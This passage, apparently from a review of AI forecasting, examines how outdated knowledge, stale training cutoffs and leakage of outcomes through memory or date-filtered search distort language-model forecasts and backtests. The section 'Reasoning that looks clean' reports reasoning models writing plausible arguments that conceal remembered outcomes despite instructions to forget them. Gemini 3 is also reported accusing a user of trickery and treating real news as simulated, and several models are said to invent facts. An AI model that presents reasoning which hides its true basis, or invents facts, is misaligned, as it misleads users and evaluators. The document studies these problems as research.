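Even if the average loss is small, a single outdated fact can ruin a forecast. Wrong knowledge seems to hurt accuracy more than missing knowledge does. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026, *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*) asked four models to recall how 1,300 prediction markets from 2023 and 2024 had ended. They compared each model's forecasting score on a market with how well the model remembered the ten most similar ones. Brier scores were about 0.02 worse when the share of similar markets a model misremembered was ten percentage points higher, but less than 0.01 worse for the same increase in the share it could not recall. These are correlations, and the markets with known outcomes had closed before the models' cutoffs, so the scores partly measure memory itself. For markets that were still open, the researchers could only compare forecasts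 with prices. Models that recalled similar events better came closer to the price, but the link was weaker.

Models can misjudge new products and news about people even when search finds them. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post, quotes reasoning that Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced with search in early 2026. When asked which language models were at the frontier, Gemini found pages about GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, but described them as speculative. A model that reasons this way starts forecasting with an outdated picture of AI progress. Gemini also called search results "almost certainly simulated" because they described JD Vance as vice-president and reported the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk.

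Old figures are harder to spot because they look like ordinary facts. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on workplace tasks, describes an agent that had to report on a company's Series F funding round. Its search did not find current information, and it gave details of the earlier Series D round without warning that they might be out of date. The same error occurred in two different agent programs, which suggests that the model caused it. A forecast of the company's next valuation would then start from an outdated figure. *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026*, a collection of survey answers from people who entered bots in a Metaculus tournament, suggests that such errors are common. Bot maker #33 wrote that many of the bot's mistakes came from "not having the latest specific relevant value" or from underestimating how much a figure could vary.

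Models also name the wrong office-holders, sometimes even when they have learned the right ones. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes open-weight models that have learned both the old and the new holder of a position but give the old one by default. The researchers counted a case only if they could get the newer name out of the model in some other way. A likely cause is that the training text mentions the earlier holder far more often. In Afifi and colleagues' Iran forecast, the model made a related error by researching Donald Trump as a candidate instead of as president.

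Some models do not accept the current date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Its pretraining data ran only through 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that, without internet access, the model denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date only once it could search online. Search did not always resolve the problem. The reasoning quoted in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* considers whether the system clock was wrong and whether the user wanted predictions written up as news. A newsletter writer who used Gemini 3 as an editor reports in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that it treated factual articles about 2025 as fiction.

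Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the first of these posts, and neither post scored any forecasts. But a mistake about the date would directly affect a forecast, because the model would miscalculate the time left. If a question closes at the end of 2026 and the model forecasts as if it were still 2024, it allows two years for an event that has only a few months to happen.

By the bot makers' accounts, the error that lost the most points was treating an open question as already resolved. Suppose a question opens in June and asks whether a company will release a new model before September. A bot that finds a release from May may answer 99%, although only a release after the opening date counts. Bot maker #45's prompt did not tell the bot to assume that the event in a question had not happened yet. The maker estimated that this omission lost 90 points of peer score, which measures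 how a forecast did against those of the other participants. Bot maker #33 blamed a similar omission for its worst result, which was almost twice as bad as its next worst. Better search would not have fixed the error, and might have made it worse by turning up the earlier event.

A model that lacks a current fact may also invent one. *Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice* compared eleven models that answered factual sub-questions using web search, five of them in two search set-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five sub-questions for each of ten tournament questions, asking for facts a forecaster would need to look up. The author then checked samples of the reported facts by hand. GPT-4o, which the author already suspected, made up the most. Models that ran their own agentic searches reported more facts, and generally more reliable ones, than models given a fixed set of results.

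Comparing models with one another caught few of the invented facts. Among 50 facts checked by hand, the author found one outright invention in the half reported by only one model and two false statements in the half reported by several. These are too few errors to show which half was more reliable. A larger automated check found that facts reported by several models were only slightly more likely to be true, but the checking program agreed with the author just 65% of the time. Invented and outdated facts have the same effect on a forecast. If a research summary says a candidate is still running after they have left the race, the forecast will give a real chance to an impossible outcome.

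### A worked example with an old price

The model in the earlier interest-rate example has training data that stop at the start of January. The share price it learned in training is 100. By 1 June the price has risen to 130, and the question is whether the share will close above 125 on 1 September. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the price is as likely to rise as to fall over the three months, and that its changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The true chance is then 63%. The table shows the model's forecast from different starting points and the expected Brier score for each.

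| Starting point | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| January price, taken as today's | 5% | 0.57 |
| January price, allowing for eight months of change | 15% | 0.46 |
| Halfway between the January and June prices | 25% | 0.38 |
| June price, found by search | 63% | 0.23 |

Most of the error in the first row comes from the old price. A model that accounts for the age of its information can limit the error by allowing for more change, as in the second row, but its forecast still starts from the old price. In the third row, the model finds the new price but gives the old one equal weight. Search lowers the expected score to 0.23 if the model relies fully on the price it finds. The remaining error comes from uncertainty about the summer, which search can't remove.

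Looking up the current price does not correct a model's outdated estimate of how much prices move. Suppose the share has become twice as volatile since January, so the standard deviation is now 30. For a threshold of 125, this makes little difference: the true chance is 57%, and a model that assumes the old volatility would estimate 63%. For a threshold of 175, however, the true chance is about 7%, and the same model would estimate 0.1%. To avoid that error, it would also have to look up the recent price history, which it may not do. The second half of bot maker #33's complaint is about this problem.

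Updating the starting value of an old forecast can capture most of the gain from making a new one. *When Is Fresh AI Stock Analysis Worth It?* (2026) compares ways to update old AI-written reports on 203 real stocks after their share prices have changed. For example, if a report set a target of 110 when the price was 100 and the price is now 130, keeping the target means predicting a 15% fall, while keeping the 10% growth rate means predicting a price of 143. Over about three months, forecasts that kept the old target missed the actual return by an average of 15.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for fresh reports. Applying the old growth rate to the new price achieved 97.7% of that improvement without any new analysis.

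Even a forecast of no change had an average error of only 13.7 points, so most of the improvement came from dropping the old level. The old target in this test came from an earlier report, not from a model's training, but an outdated level from training would affect the error in the same way. The remaining error of more than 13 points also shows that the new price and the new analysis contained little information about the next three months.

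### When models set retrieved text aside

The third row of the table assumes that a model may find the right figure but not fully use it, and research on conflicting evidence suggests that this is a real risk. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) notes that when a prompt contains both text that supports the answer a model learned in training and text that contradicts it, the model tends to give the learned answer. This tendency is stronger in larger models, so using a more capable model may not solve the problem.

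A news search often returns this mixture because old articles stay online after the facts change. For example, a search for a company's chief executive may return five profiles of the person who left last year and one report of the successor's appointment. The profiles match the model's training data, so the model can easily treat the one new report as an error. Gemini's reasoning about "alternate reality or satire" is an extreme version of this mistake, in which the model treated search results as suspect because they contradicted its training data.

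## Backtests on events the model was trained on

Models can remember outcomes from before their training cutoff, so a clean backtest has to use questions about later events, and there are very few of these for the newest models. Paleka and colleagues point out that the usable period is shrinking because developers now train on text from closer to the release date and replace their models sooner. Claude Fable 5.1 has training data up to June 2026, so a researcher who tests it in early December has about five months of clean questions, or three months if they take the safer approach of counting from its release on 1 September.

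Three months of questions is too short a period to test forecasts made a year ahead. To compare several models on the same questions, researchers must either start the test period after the latest training cutoff among them or leave out the newest models. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), a study of company takeovers, leaves out the newest models. Its test period starts on 31 January 2025, and it includes only models whose knowledge ends before then, which excludes Claude Opus 4.7 and every later Claude model. Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting may become impossible if developers begin to update their models continuously.

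Older questions are far more plentiful, so some researchers use them anyway and tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. The later knowledge is still in the model's parameters, so this method works only if an instruction can keep that knowledge from affecting the forecast.

### Telling a model to forget

Such instructions work fairly well when a question asks directly for the forbidden fact. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models succeeded about 82.5% of the time on facts that had since changed, and about 70% on words that had since gained new meanings. They did much worse when a later event affected the answer but the question did not mention it, as is true of many forecasting questions. For example, a question about airline revenue in 2020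 does not mention the pandemic, but a model that remembers the pandemic will struggle to answer as if it had never happened. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tries to strengthen the instruction with prompts based on recall.

Li and colleagues tested the method on forecasting itself, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments (470 in one passage of the paper). Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' stated cutoffs, in April 2024, and 276 after the latest, in January 2025. Each model answered every question under four conditions. The prompt either did or did not tell it to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and either did or did not ask it to reason in writing first. The researchers averaged three runs per condition and then calculated

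gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions

If the instruction worked, remembered outcomes would give no advantage on the earlier questions, and the gap would be close to zero. The share of the gap that the instruction closes is

share closed = 1 − (gap with the instruction / gap without it)

The instruction closed 48% of the gap, leaving 52%. That 52% is a share of the original gap, not a 52% difference in Brier score, although *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the field by Metaculus, reports it as a "52% Brier gap". The remaining gap averaged about 0.07 Brier points across the nine models when they answered directly, which implies a gap of about 0.14 without the instruction. A gap of 0.07 is several times the 0.015 improvement that ForecastBench recorded between two leading models released a year apart.

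Telling a model to forget an outcome can narrow the gap even if the model still uses what it remembers. Suppose it remembers that an event happened and would normally answer 95%. Told to forget, it may imitate uncertainty by answering 70%. Its Brier score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.09, which is more like the score of a real forecast, but the 70% still depends on the remembered outcome. Even if the instruction closed the whole gap, we would not know what the model would have forecast in 2023.

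The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, leaving gaps of 0.010 and 0.111. These figures imply gaps of roughly 0.11 and 0.17 without the instruction, so the models seem to have memorized a good deal about both subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that events such as elections are hard for a model to suppress because they are covered so heavily. This is a problem for researchers because the events that attract the most forecasting questions also tend to get the most coverage.

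### Reasoning that looks clean

Asking models to write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. Without the cutoff instruction, it made forecasts worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones, probably because models recalled the outcome when answering directly and writing out an argument interfered with that recall. With the instruction, written reasoning made little difference.

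The gap in Brier scores remained even though the models' reasoning also showed almost no sign of the leakage. GPT-4o checked the reasoning for references to anything after the simulated date and found none in 98.8% of answers from models trained specifically to reason and 98.2% of answers from the others. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of GPT-4o's judgments in a sample of 36.

It was larger for the three reasoning models, at 0.086 compared with 0.064 for the other six. With written reasoning, the figures were 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues think that training rewards these models for both obeying instructions and answering correctly, so they learn to write acceptable arguments that lead to the answer they remember. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The reasoning models may just remember more, since the other group includes a small model with 20 billion parameters.

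Leakage can be hard to recognise by reading a model's answer. Some cases are obvious. Asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and listed parliamentary ratifications that it was not supposed to use. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, it answered 4% and cited the rarity of quick ceasefires. Li and colleagues suspect that it was justifying an outcome in its training data, but a careful forecaster who did not know the outcome could have written the same thing.

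*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a filter that checks the model's reasoning for evidence from after the cutoff, has the model answer again without it, and builds the final forecast only from evidence that passed the check. The filter can remove a breach like the one in the NATO answer, but not knowledge that shifts the probability without appearing in the text.

### Leakage or harder questions

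The gap could also have arisen because the later questions were harder, but two results count against this. Human scores, which Li and colleagues based only on forecasts from the first two weeks of each question, were similar for both groups. And on questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained on data from those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, which was not, scored 0.204.

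DeepSeek scored about 0.09 worse on questions from after both cutoffs than on the late-2024 questions, while GPT-5.1 scored less than 0.01 worse. A change in difficulty should have affected both models.

Some doubts remain about this comparison:

- Li and colleagues report neither the number of late-2024 questions nor a margin of error.
- They give DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in their list of models and January 2025 in the comparison. If December is right, DeepSeek may not have known the outcomes from the last weeks of the year, and the comparison would understate the leakage.
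- One example in the group of later questions is whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered it, has a stated cutoff of January 2025, so the division between known and unknown outcomes was not perfectly clean.
- DeepSeek had also read the news leading up to the late-2024 events. Some of its advantage may come from this background and not from the outcomes themselves.

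The last point makes the size of the leakage uncertain, though the instruction to ignore all news after 2022 still failed. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows how misleading a comparison of earlier and later questions can be. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so the models should not have known any outcomes. Relative to the human crowd, four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of their questions, by as much as 0.061. This difference seems to come from recency, the advantage of fresher background knowledge, although researchers usually read such a pattern as leakage.

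Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate recency from leakage, however many questions a researcher collects. The researcher also needs some outside reference. One option is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since only memory of outcomes should end so abruptly. The other is to compare the model with a second model that can't have seen the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tested both methods on pairs of models in which they had deliberately planted leakage. They detected the planted leakage and found none in a clean model. Among leading models, they detected one jump at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five models whose simple before-and-after scores had looked suspicious, although they could have missed a small effect.

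By this standard, the remaining gap of 0.07 is weak evidence on its own, because recency can produce a gap almost as large. Li and colleagues' case for leakage depends on the sudden jumps they found at two models' training cutoffs and on the comparison between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1.

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaky forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast *h* and the outcome *o*, where *w* is the weight on the outcome:

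leaky forecast = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *o*

If a model partly remembers an outcome and gives that memory a weight of *w* in its forecast, its error is multiplied by (1 − *w*) and its Brier score by (1 − *w*)². For example, a 40% forecast made without any memory of the outcome scores 0.36 if the event happened. A weight of 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09, a 75% reduction. A weight of 0.3 reduces the score by 51%. The score improves most on outcomes that surprised people at the time, where a forecast made without memory would have scored worst and a backtest would otherwise be most informative.

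### When the stated cutoff is wrong

Limiting a backtest to questions from after the model's training cutoff keeps out events it was trained on only if the published cutoff is accurate. Developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to help researchers separate outcomes in the training data from later ones.

A model's denial that it knows of an event is poor evidence of ignorance. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing of any later events. Asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no record of a specific meeting. When Paleka and colleagues added a line to the prompt stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The meeting was not officially announced until 8 November, though they concede that the model may have guessed, since the press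 had discussed the possibility of a meeting as early as October.

Even if researchers use the release date as the limit, the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a user's question) can contain later information. In Claude's app, the system prompt for a model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Researchers can avoid this by using the model without the app.

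Fine-tuning a model on resolved forecasting questions can also give it knowledge of later events, because it learns some outcomes along with any general skill. If the training set includes the winner of an election, the model can infer who won the primaries, so a later question about the primaries no longer tests forecasting. The takeover study deals with this by splitting its cases by date, and its model is fine-tuned only on the outcomes of deals in the training set. Paleka and colleagues note that ordering training questions by date also has a drawback, because the model then learns mainly to forecast over short periods.

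### The dispute over a "superhuman" forecaster

In September 2024, a small error in an assumed cutoff became part of a public dispute. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, announced a forecasting program called FiveThirtyNine, which used GPT-4o to search for news, weigh arguments on each side and write a probability. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote that it performed about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters. They called it superhuman because they considered such crowds mostly superhuman. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the program's accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

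Danny Halawi, who led the work on the early retrieval system described above, ran the Center's code on 324 other questions, all of which opened after November 2023. The program did much worse than the crowd this time. The discussion thread *AI forecasting bots incoming* quotes Halawi's results, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the Brier scores from the original test:

| Test | Questions | FiveThirtyNine | Metaculus crowd |
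|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, before recalibration | 177 | 0.0999 | 0.0952 |
| Center for AI Safety, after recalibration | 177 | 0.0934 | 0.0952 |
| Halawi | 324 | 0.195 | 0.141 |

Halawi also disputed the Center's assumption that GPT-4o had no information from after its stated cutoff of October 2023. The model had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, and one of the 177 questions was about this event.

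The original lead was too small to support the claim even without any leakage. It was 0.0018 per question, or about 0.3 Brier points over the whole set. Remembering the outcomes of just two questions that the program would otherwise have forecast at 50% would improve its total by 0.5 points, more than the entire lead. The program also led only after Platt scaling, which the Center did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* asks whether the program would still win if the crowd got the same treatment. The objection is sound, although FutureSearch sells forecasting systems and disclosed that a simple superhuman program would make much of its work obsolete.

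A cutoff that was wrong by a few weeks probably can't explain the whole difference between the two tests. The program went from a tiny lead to a deficit of 0.054 per question. A swing that large on 177 questions would require the model to have memorized the outcomes of about 40 that were otherwise coin-flips. Commenters said the unreliable date limits on the program's news searches were another likely source of the difference. Halawi's questions were also harder, as the crowd's own score shows. One commenter wanted a second replication before drawing conclusions, which was reasonable for results posted in an informal thread.

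Phan and colleagues said they did not mean that the program was superhuman in every respect, and acknowledged that it did poorly on very recent events. By default, it still made forecasts as if Biden were running for re-election. A backtest can therefore overstate a model's forecasting ability when the events are in its training data, while outdated information makes the same model's live forecasts less accurate. A member of the Metaculus team invited the Center to enter the program in a live tournament and offered to pay for the Center's use of the model.

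### Checking a model with a very recent cutoff

FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* has 2,386 questions with forecast dates in late April or May 2026, and lets models search a stored copy of the web. Claude Opus 5 had the best score of any single model, 0.120, compared with 0.132 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, so it might have seen some outcomes. FutureSearch ran four kinds of check before publishing the score.

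FutureSearch first asked Opus 5 about events in May 2026 that were hard to guess, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest. The model had to choose an answer, so it could not refuse a question it was able to answer. It got all five May questions wrong and also missed the winner of the Masters golf tournament in April. FutureSearch concluded that the model's recall faded for events from around March, about two months before its stated cutoff.

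The timing of the questions also counted against leakage. Opus 5 had a smaller advantage over other models on questions that resolved within days of late May than on those that resolved six weeks later. A model that remembered outcomes would be expected to have a larger advantage on the earlier questions. Opus 5 can't have read the later outcomes in training, so leakage can't explain its advantage on those questions. Zhang and Stadie's result means that timing alone can't prove that a backtest is free of leakage.

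FutureSearch then looked for suspicious confidence. Opus 5 made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models, and it was never both nearly certain and right when all the others disagreed. This check would reveal clear memories of outcomes but not vague ones, which can improve a score without pushing any forecast close to 100%.

On the questions where Opus 5 beat the other models by the widest margins, every important source it cited dated from before the forecast date and was available to all of them. Most of these wins were correct predictions that something would not happen by a deadline. The source check deserves less weight than the others because, as Li and colleagues' results show, a model's reasoning can appear free of leakage even when leakage is present. Together, though, the checks make it unlikely that Opus 5 led because it remembered outcomes.

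FutureSearch estimated the training cutoffs of three models that had no published one. It asked them about events with known dates, told them to answer "UNKNOWN" instead of guessing, and took the last month they answered correctly as the cutoff. GLM-5.3's knowledge seemed to end in July 2025. Asking the models for their cutoffs was of little use, because two gave dates that were months away from the measured ones and the third never answered. The event questions have the same weakness that GPT-4o's denial exposed, since a model trained to decline questions about recent events may answer "UNKNOWN" to one it could answer correctly.

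A more recent training cutoff may improve a model's forecasts even when no outcomes leak into its training data. Opus 5 had more knowledge of the news of spring 2026 than models whose data ended in 2025, and FutureSearch thinks this could have helped it search for the right things. All the models could search the same archive, but one with prior knowledge of which negotiations had stalled or which candidates were still running could write better queries. This is a real advantage for anyone choosing a model to use now, but it will shrink as the model's knowledge becomes outdated.

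The scores do not show how much of the lead comes from this. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 share a January 2026 cutoff, yet their scores differ by 0.010, almost as much as the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data run to April, scored 0.135, slightly worse than Opus 4.8, although FutureSearch ran it at a low reasoning setting. General ability and settings matter too. Since the cutoffs on the leaderboard range from June 2025 to May 2026, FutureSearch advises readers to consider them when comparing any two models.

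## Backtests in which search returns later information

A model that saw none of a backtest's outcomes in training may still read about them when it searches the web. Most researchers try to prevent this by asking the search engine for pages dated before the forecast date. Phan and colleagues' FiveThirtyNine used such a limit, as did a 2024 system by Elvis Hsieh, Preston Fu and Jonathan Chen. FutureSearch criticised the 2024 system for comparing a crowd's forecasts from 15 April with model forecasts made at an unspecified later date. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's Search Liaison, the company's spokesperson on how search works, has said that the operators for filtering results by date are still in beta.

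### An audit of two search engines

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often search engines' date filters fail. The study used 393 Metaculus tournament questions that resolved between 2021 and 2025. A model wrote 10 to 20 queries for each question, and the researchers ran them on Google and DuckDuckGo with the filters set to return only pages from before the day the question opened. Google returned roughly 100 pages per question. DuckDuckGo returned roughly 90 and gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

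OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then read each page, or the most relevant passages of a long one, and rated how much the page's later information revealed. The prompt included the outcome and explained the scale with an invented question about whether countries X and Y would both ratify a treaty by 2024:

| Rating | Meaning | Example of later information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or irrelevant | A copyright notice from 2024 |
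| 1 | On the topic but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group |
| 2 | Weak hint | X joined a related initiative |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or an answer to part of the question | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | The official registry lists X as having ratified and Y as ineligible |

About a third of the pages contained something from after the question opened. Much of it was harmless, but one revealing page can be enough to spoil a forecast, so the researchers also counted the questions with at least one page at each level:

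| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages read | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a page rated 1 or more | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Questions with a page rated 2 or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with a page rated 3 or more (major leakage) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with a page rated 4 (direct answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Pages for older questions contained later information more often, presumably because there had been more time to update them. On Google, the share was 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022, 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025. DuckDuckGo's figures were similar. A backtest of a current model has to use questions that are only months old, so its rate may be lower still. The audit did not cover news services such as those in Halawi and colleagues' system, and their rates may also differ.

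### How far to trust the ratings

Two people also rated 134 of the pages, reviewed each other's ratings and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model's rating matched theirs on 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same. Of the 23 pages the model rated 4, the human raters agreed on 18 and gave the other five a 3, which still means major leakage. The figures for direct answers may therefore be a little high.

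The 71% and 81% figures are less certain. A question counts towards them if a single page out of about 100 qualifies, so even rare false positives can inflate them. The model gave a 3 to one of the 68 pages that the human raters had scored 0 or 1, and to six of the 19 they had scored 2. If it wrongly gave a 3 to 1% of harmless pages, 63% of questions with 100 harmless pages would appear to have major leakage. Sixty-eight pages are too few to estimate an error rate that low. The researchers also checked the prompt against the human ratings while refining it, which may have made the agreement look better than it would on new pages. But the model could also have missed leaks, because it read only selected passages of long pages.

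*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* supports the audit by measuring leakage in the forecaster's reasoning instead of in the pages. The method splits the reasoning into single claims, checks whether each was public before the forecast date, and estimates each claim's influence from how the forecast changes when different combinations of claims are included. On 827 ForecastBench questions, leaked claims accounted for 16.7% to 18.5% of the total influence for three models with date-filtered search, and 0.2% to 0.6% without search. All the questions resolved after the models' training cutoffs, so nearly all the leaked claims must have come from search.

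### How later information gets past a date filter

A date filter can select a page by its original publication date, but the forecaster reads the current version. El Lahib and colleagues found four ways this lets in later information.

The simplest way for search to return later information is through a page that was updated after the question opened. One forecasting question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google returned a database of North Korean missile launches that was first published in 2017, but its editors had kept adding launches through 2023.

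Lists of related articles can leak the answer even if the article itself hasn't changed. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article whose main text contained no later information, but one of the related stories listed beside it described a launch in December 2023.

Some pages carry the wrong date. Another question from November 2021 asked whether an additional state would join NATO before 2024. One search result was a Council on Foreign Relations page that was labelled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining in 2023. A program that checks the date printed on each page would not have excluded this one. Paleka and colleagues found a similar case when they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. They limited the results to January to September of that year, but the search returned a page dated 14 January that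 highlighted the prize.

A page that omits an event can also reveal that it did not happen. For a question on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a model could infer that none had happened. El Lahib and colleagues capped the rating for such omissions at 3, since even a thorough source can leave something out.

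Data revised after the forecast date also bring later information into backtests. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many financial databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest set in 2000 could use numbers that no investor had at the time.

### Old pages ranked with today's knowledge

Even if a search engine could remove every page containing later information, it would still choose and order the remaining pages with today's algorithms, which reflect what has since become important. Suppose analysts disagreed in March about whether a merger would go through, and it did. People may have linked more often to the articles that got it right, so a search limited to March could put those articles first. The results would then favour the correct answer, even though every page dated from March.

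Paleka and colleagues collected examples that fit this explanation:

- A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, gave prominence to an article on how the Electoral College works. The date had no strong link to US politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.
- A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.
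- A search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas did not attack Israel on that date until 2023. For comparison, a search for "June 18" returned mostly neutral results about the date and did not even mention the Battle of Waterloo.
- A search for "Yamal", limited to the first half of 2022, returned a fan-forum discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, then 14, among its top five results.

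They picked these cases by hand and can't see how the search engine ranks pages, so they present the connection to later events as a strong hypothesis. Nobody has measured how much this effect improves forecasts. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* also lists the search engine's choice of results as a source of leakage, along with the short extracts shown under each link.

Search rankings can reflect later events even when the pages themselves contain no later facts, so filtering the pages can't solve this problem. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a method that has no knowledge of the world, such as one based on word counts, or with a language model from before the forecast date. Both would probably find worse results than a modern search engine, so the backtest would understate what the forecaster could do with a good search tool.

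### The effect on forecasts

El Lahib and colleagues next tested how much leaked pages improve a forecast. They used 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's training cutoff, and for which Google had returned at least one page rated 4. The same model that had rated the pages then made forecasts with different selections of them:

| Pages supplied | Average number | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
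|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Only pages rated 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Only pages rated 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Only pages rated 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Pages with strong leakage cut the mean score by more than half. The median forecast's distance from the outcome fell from about 30 percentage points to about 12.

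Still, the model did not simply copy the answer, or its mean score would have been close to zero. The prompt stated that the conditions for a Yes "have not yet been satisfied" and that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. A model that takes this literally may dismiss an accurate report of the event as a mistake. El Lahib and colleagues attribute the slightly worse result with only the pages rated 4 to the loss of supporting evidence from the pages rated 3, but with 93 questions it could also be chance.

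The leak-free pages improved the mean score by only 0.002, so essentially all the benefit of search in this test came from later information. Search can still help without leaked pages, as it produced large gains in both Bridgewater's live test and ForecastGym. This test covers only one model and one prompt, and several features of its design made it hard for the leak-free pages to help.

One reason is that all 93 questions had a page online that gave the answer, so they are not typical even of the questions in the audit. The researchers also set the forecast date to the day each question opened, when there is usually little news about it. In Lee and colleagues' test, search helped very little at that stage and much more just before the market closed.

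The model received an average of 73.5 pages per question, chosen only because they contained nothing from after the cutoff. A normal forecasting system picks the most useful material, as Halawi and colleagues' system did with its 15 summaries. Removing the leaking pages probably also removed some of the best sources. For example, the database of North Korean launches would have been an excellent guide in November 2021 to how often the country tested missiles, but a filter has to reject the current version of the page, including the useful information it already contained then.

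Filtering can also make a forecaster look better than it is, because the pages that remain differ from those a search would have returned on the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues note that an article may have suggested the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. A forecaster working at the time would have read the misleading version, but in the backtest the filter discards the updated article, so the forecaster avoids the mistake.

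In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) got a different result using a fixed archive of Reddit posts. Search improved the Brier scores of eight of nine open-weight models on 216 Polymarket questions. Qwen3-32B, the best of the eight with search, improved from 0.234 to 0.179. But the test was designed to give search a good chance. Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which an automated check, which took into account which side had won, found strong evidence in the archive. They also set the forecast date to the day before each market closed, or to the end of January 2026 for markets that closed later. Even then, search made forecasts worse on entertainment questions, mostly about whether a song would reach number one, because the models mistook fans' enthusiasm for evidence. The value of leak-free search probably lies between the two results and depends on whether anyone had written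 something useful before the event.

### How large the false gain could be

The audit and the forecasting test together allow a rough estimate of how much leakage could improve a backtest. Suppose that 41% of the questions have a page that reveals the answer, as on Google, and that the model scores 0.108 on those and 0.242 on the rest. Its average is then

0.41 × 0.108 + 0.59 × 0.242 ≈ 0.187

Without leakage it would have scored 0.242, so the false gain is 0.055. That is nearly three times the gap of about 0.02 that ForecastBench once showed between the best model and superforecasters, and larger than the 0.03 by which Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the human crowd. People who forecast before the outcome get no such help, so a leaky backtest could make a model look better than them when it is clearly worse.

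More generally,

false gain = share of questions that leak × (score without leakage − score with leakage)

The table shows how the result changes with other values. The last row is a made-up example of a stronger forecaster, which has less to gain from later information because its score without it is already good.

| Share that leak | Score without leakage | Score with leakage | Backtest average | False gain |
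|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% (Google) | 0.242 | 0.108 | 0.187 | 0.055 |
| 55% (DuckDuckGo) | 0.242 | 0.108 | 0.168 | 0.074 |
| 15% | 0.242 | 0.108 | 0.222 | 0.020 |
| 41%, stronger forecaster | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.095 | 0.025 |

The estimate of 0.055 depends on several assumptions, some of which make it too high and others too low:

- The model gets as much help from leaks as it did when it saw only strongly leaking pages. In a real backtest those pages would be mixed with dozens of others, although a system that ranks pages by relevance might put them at the top.
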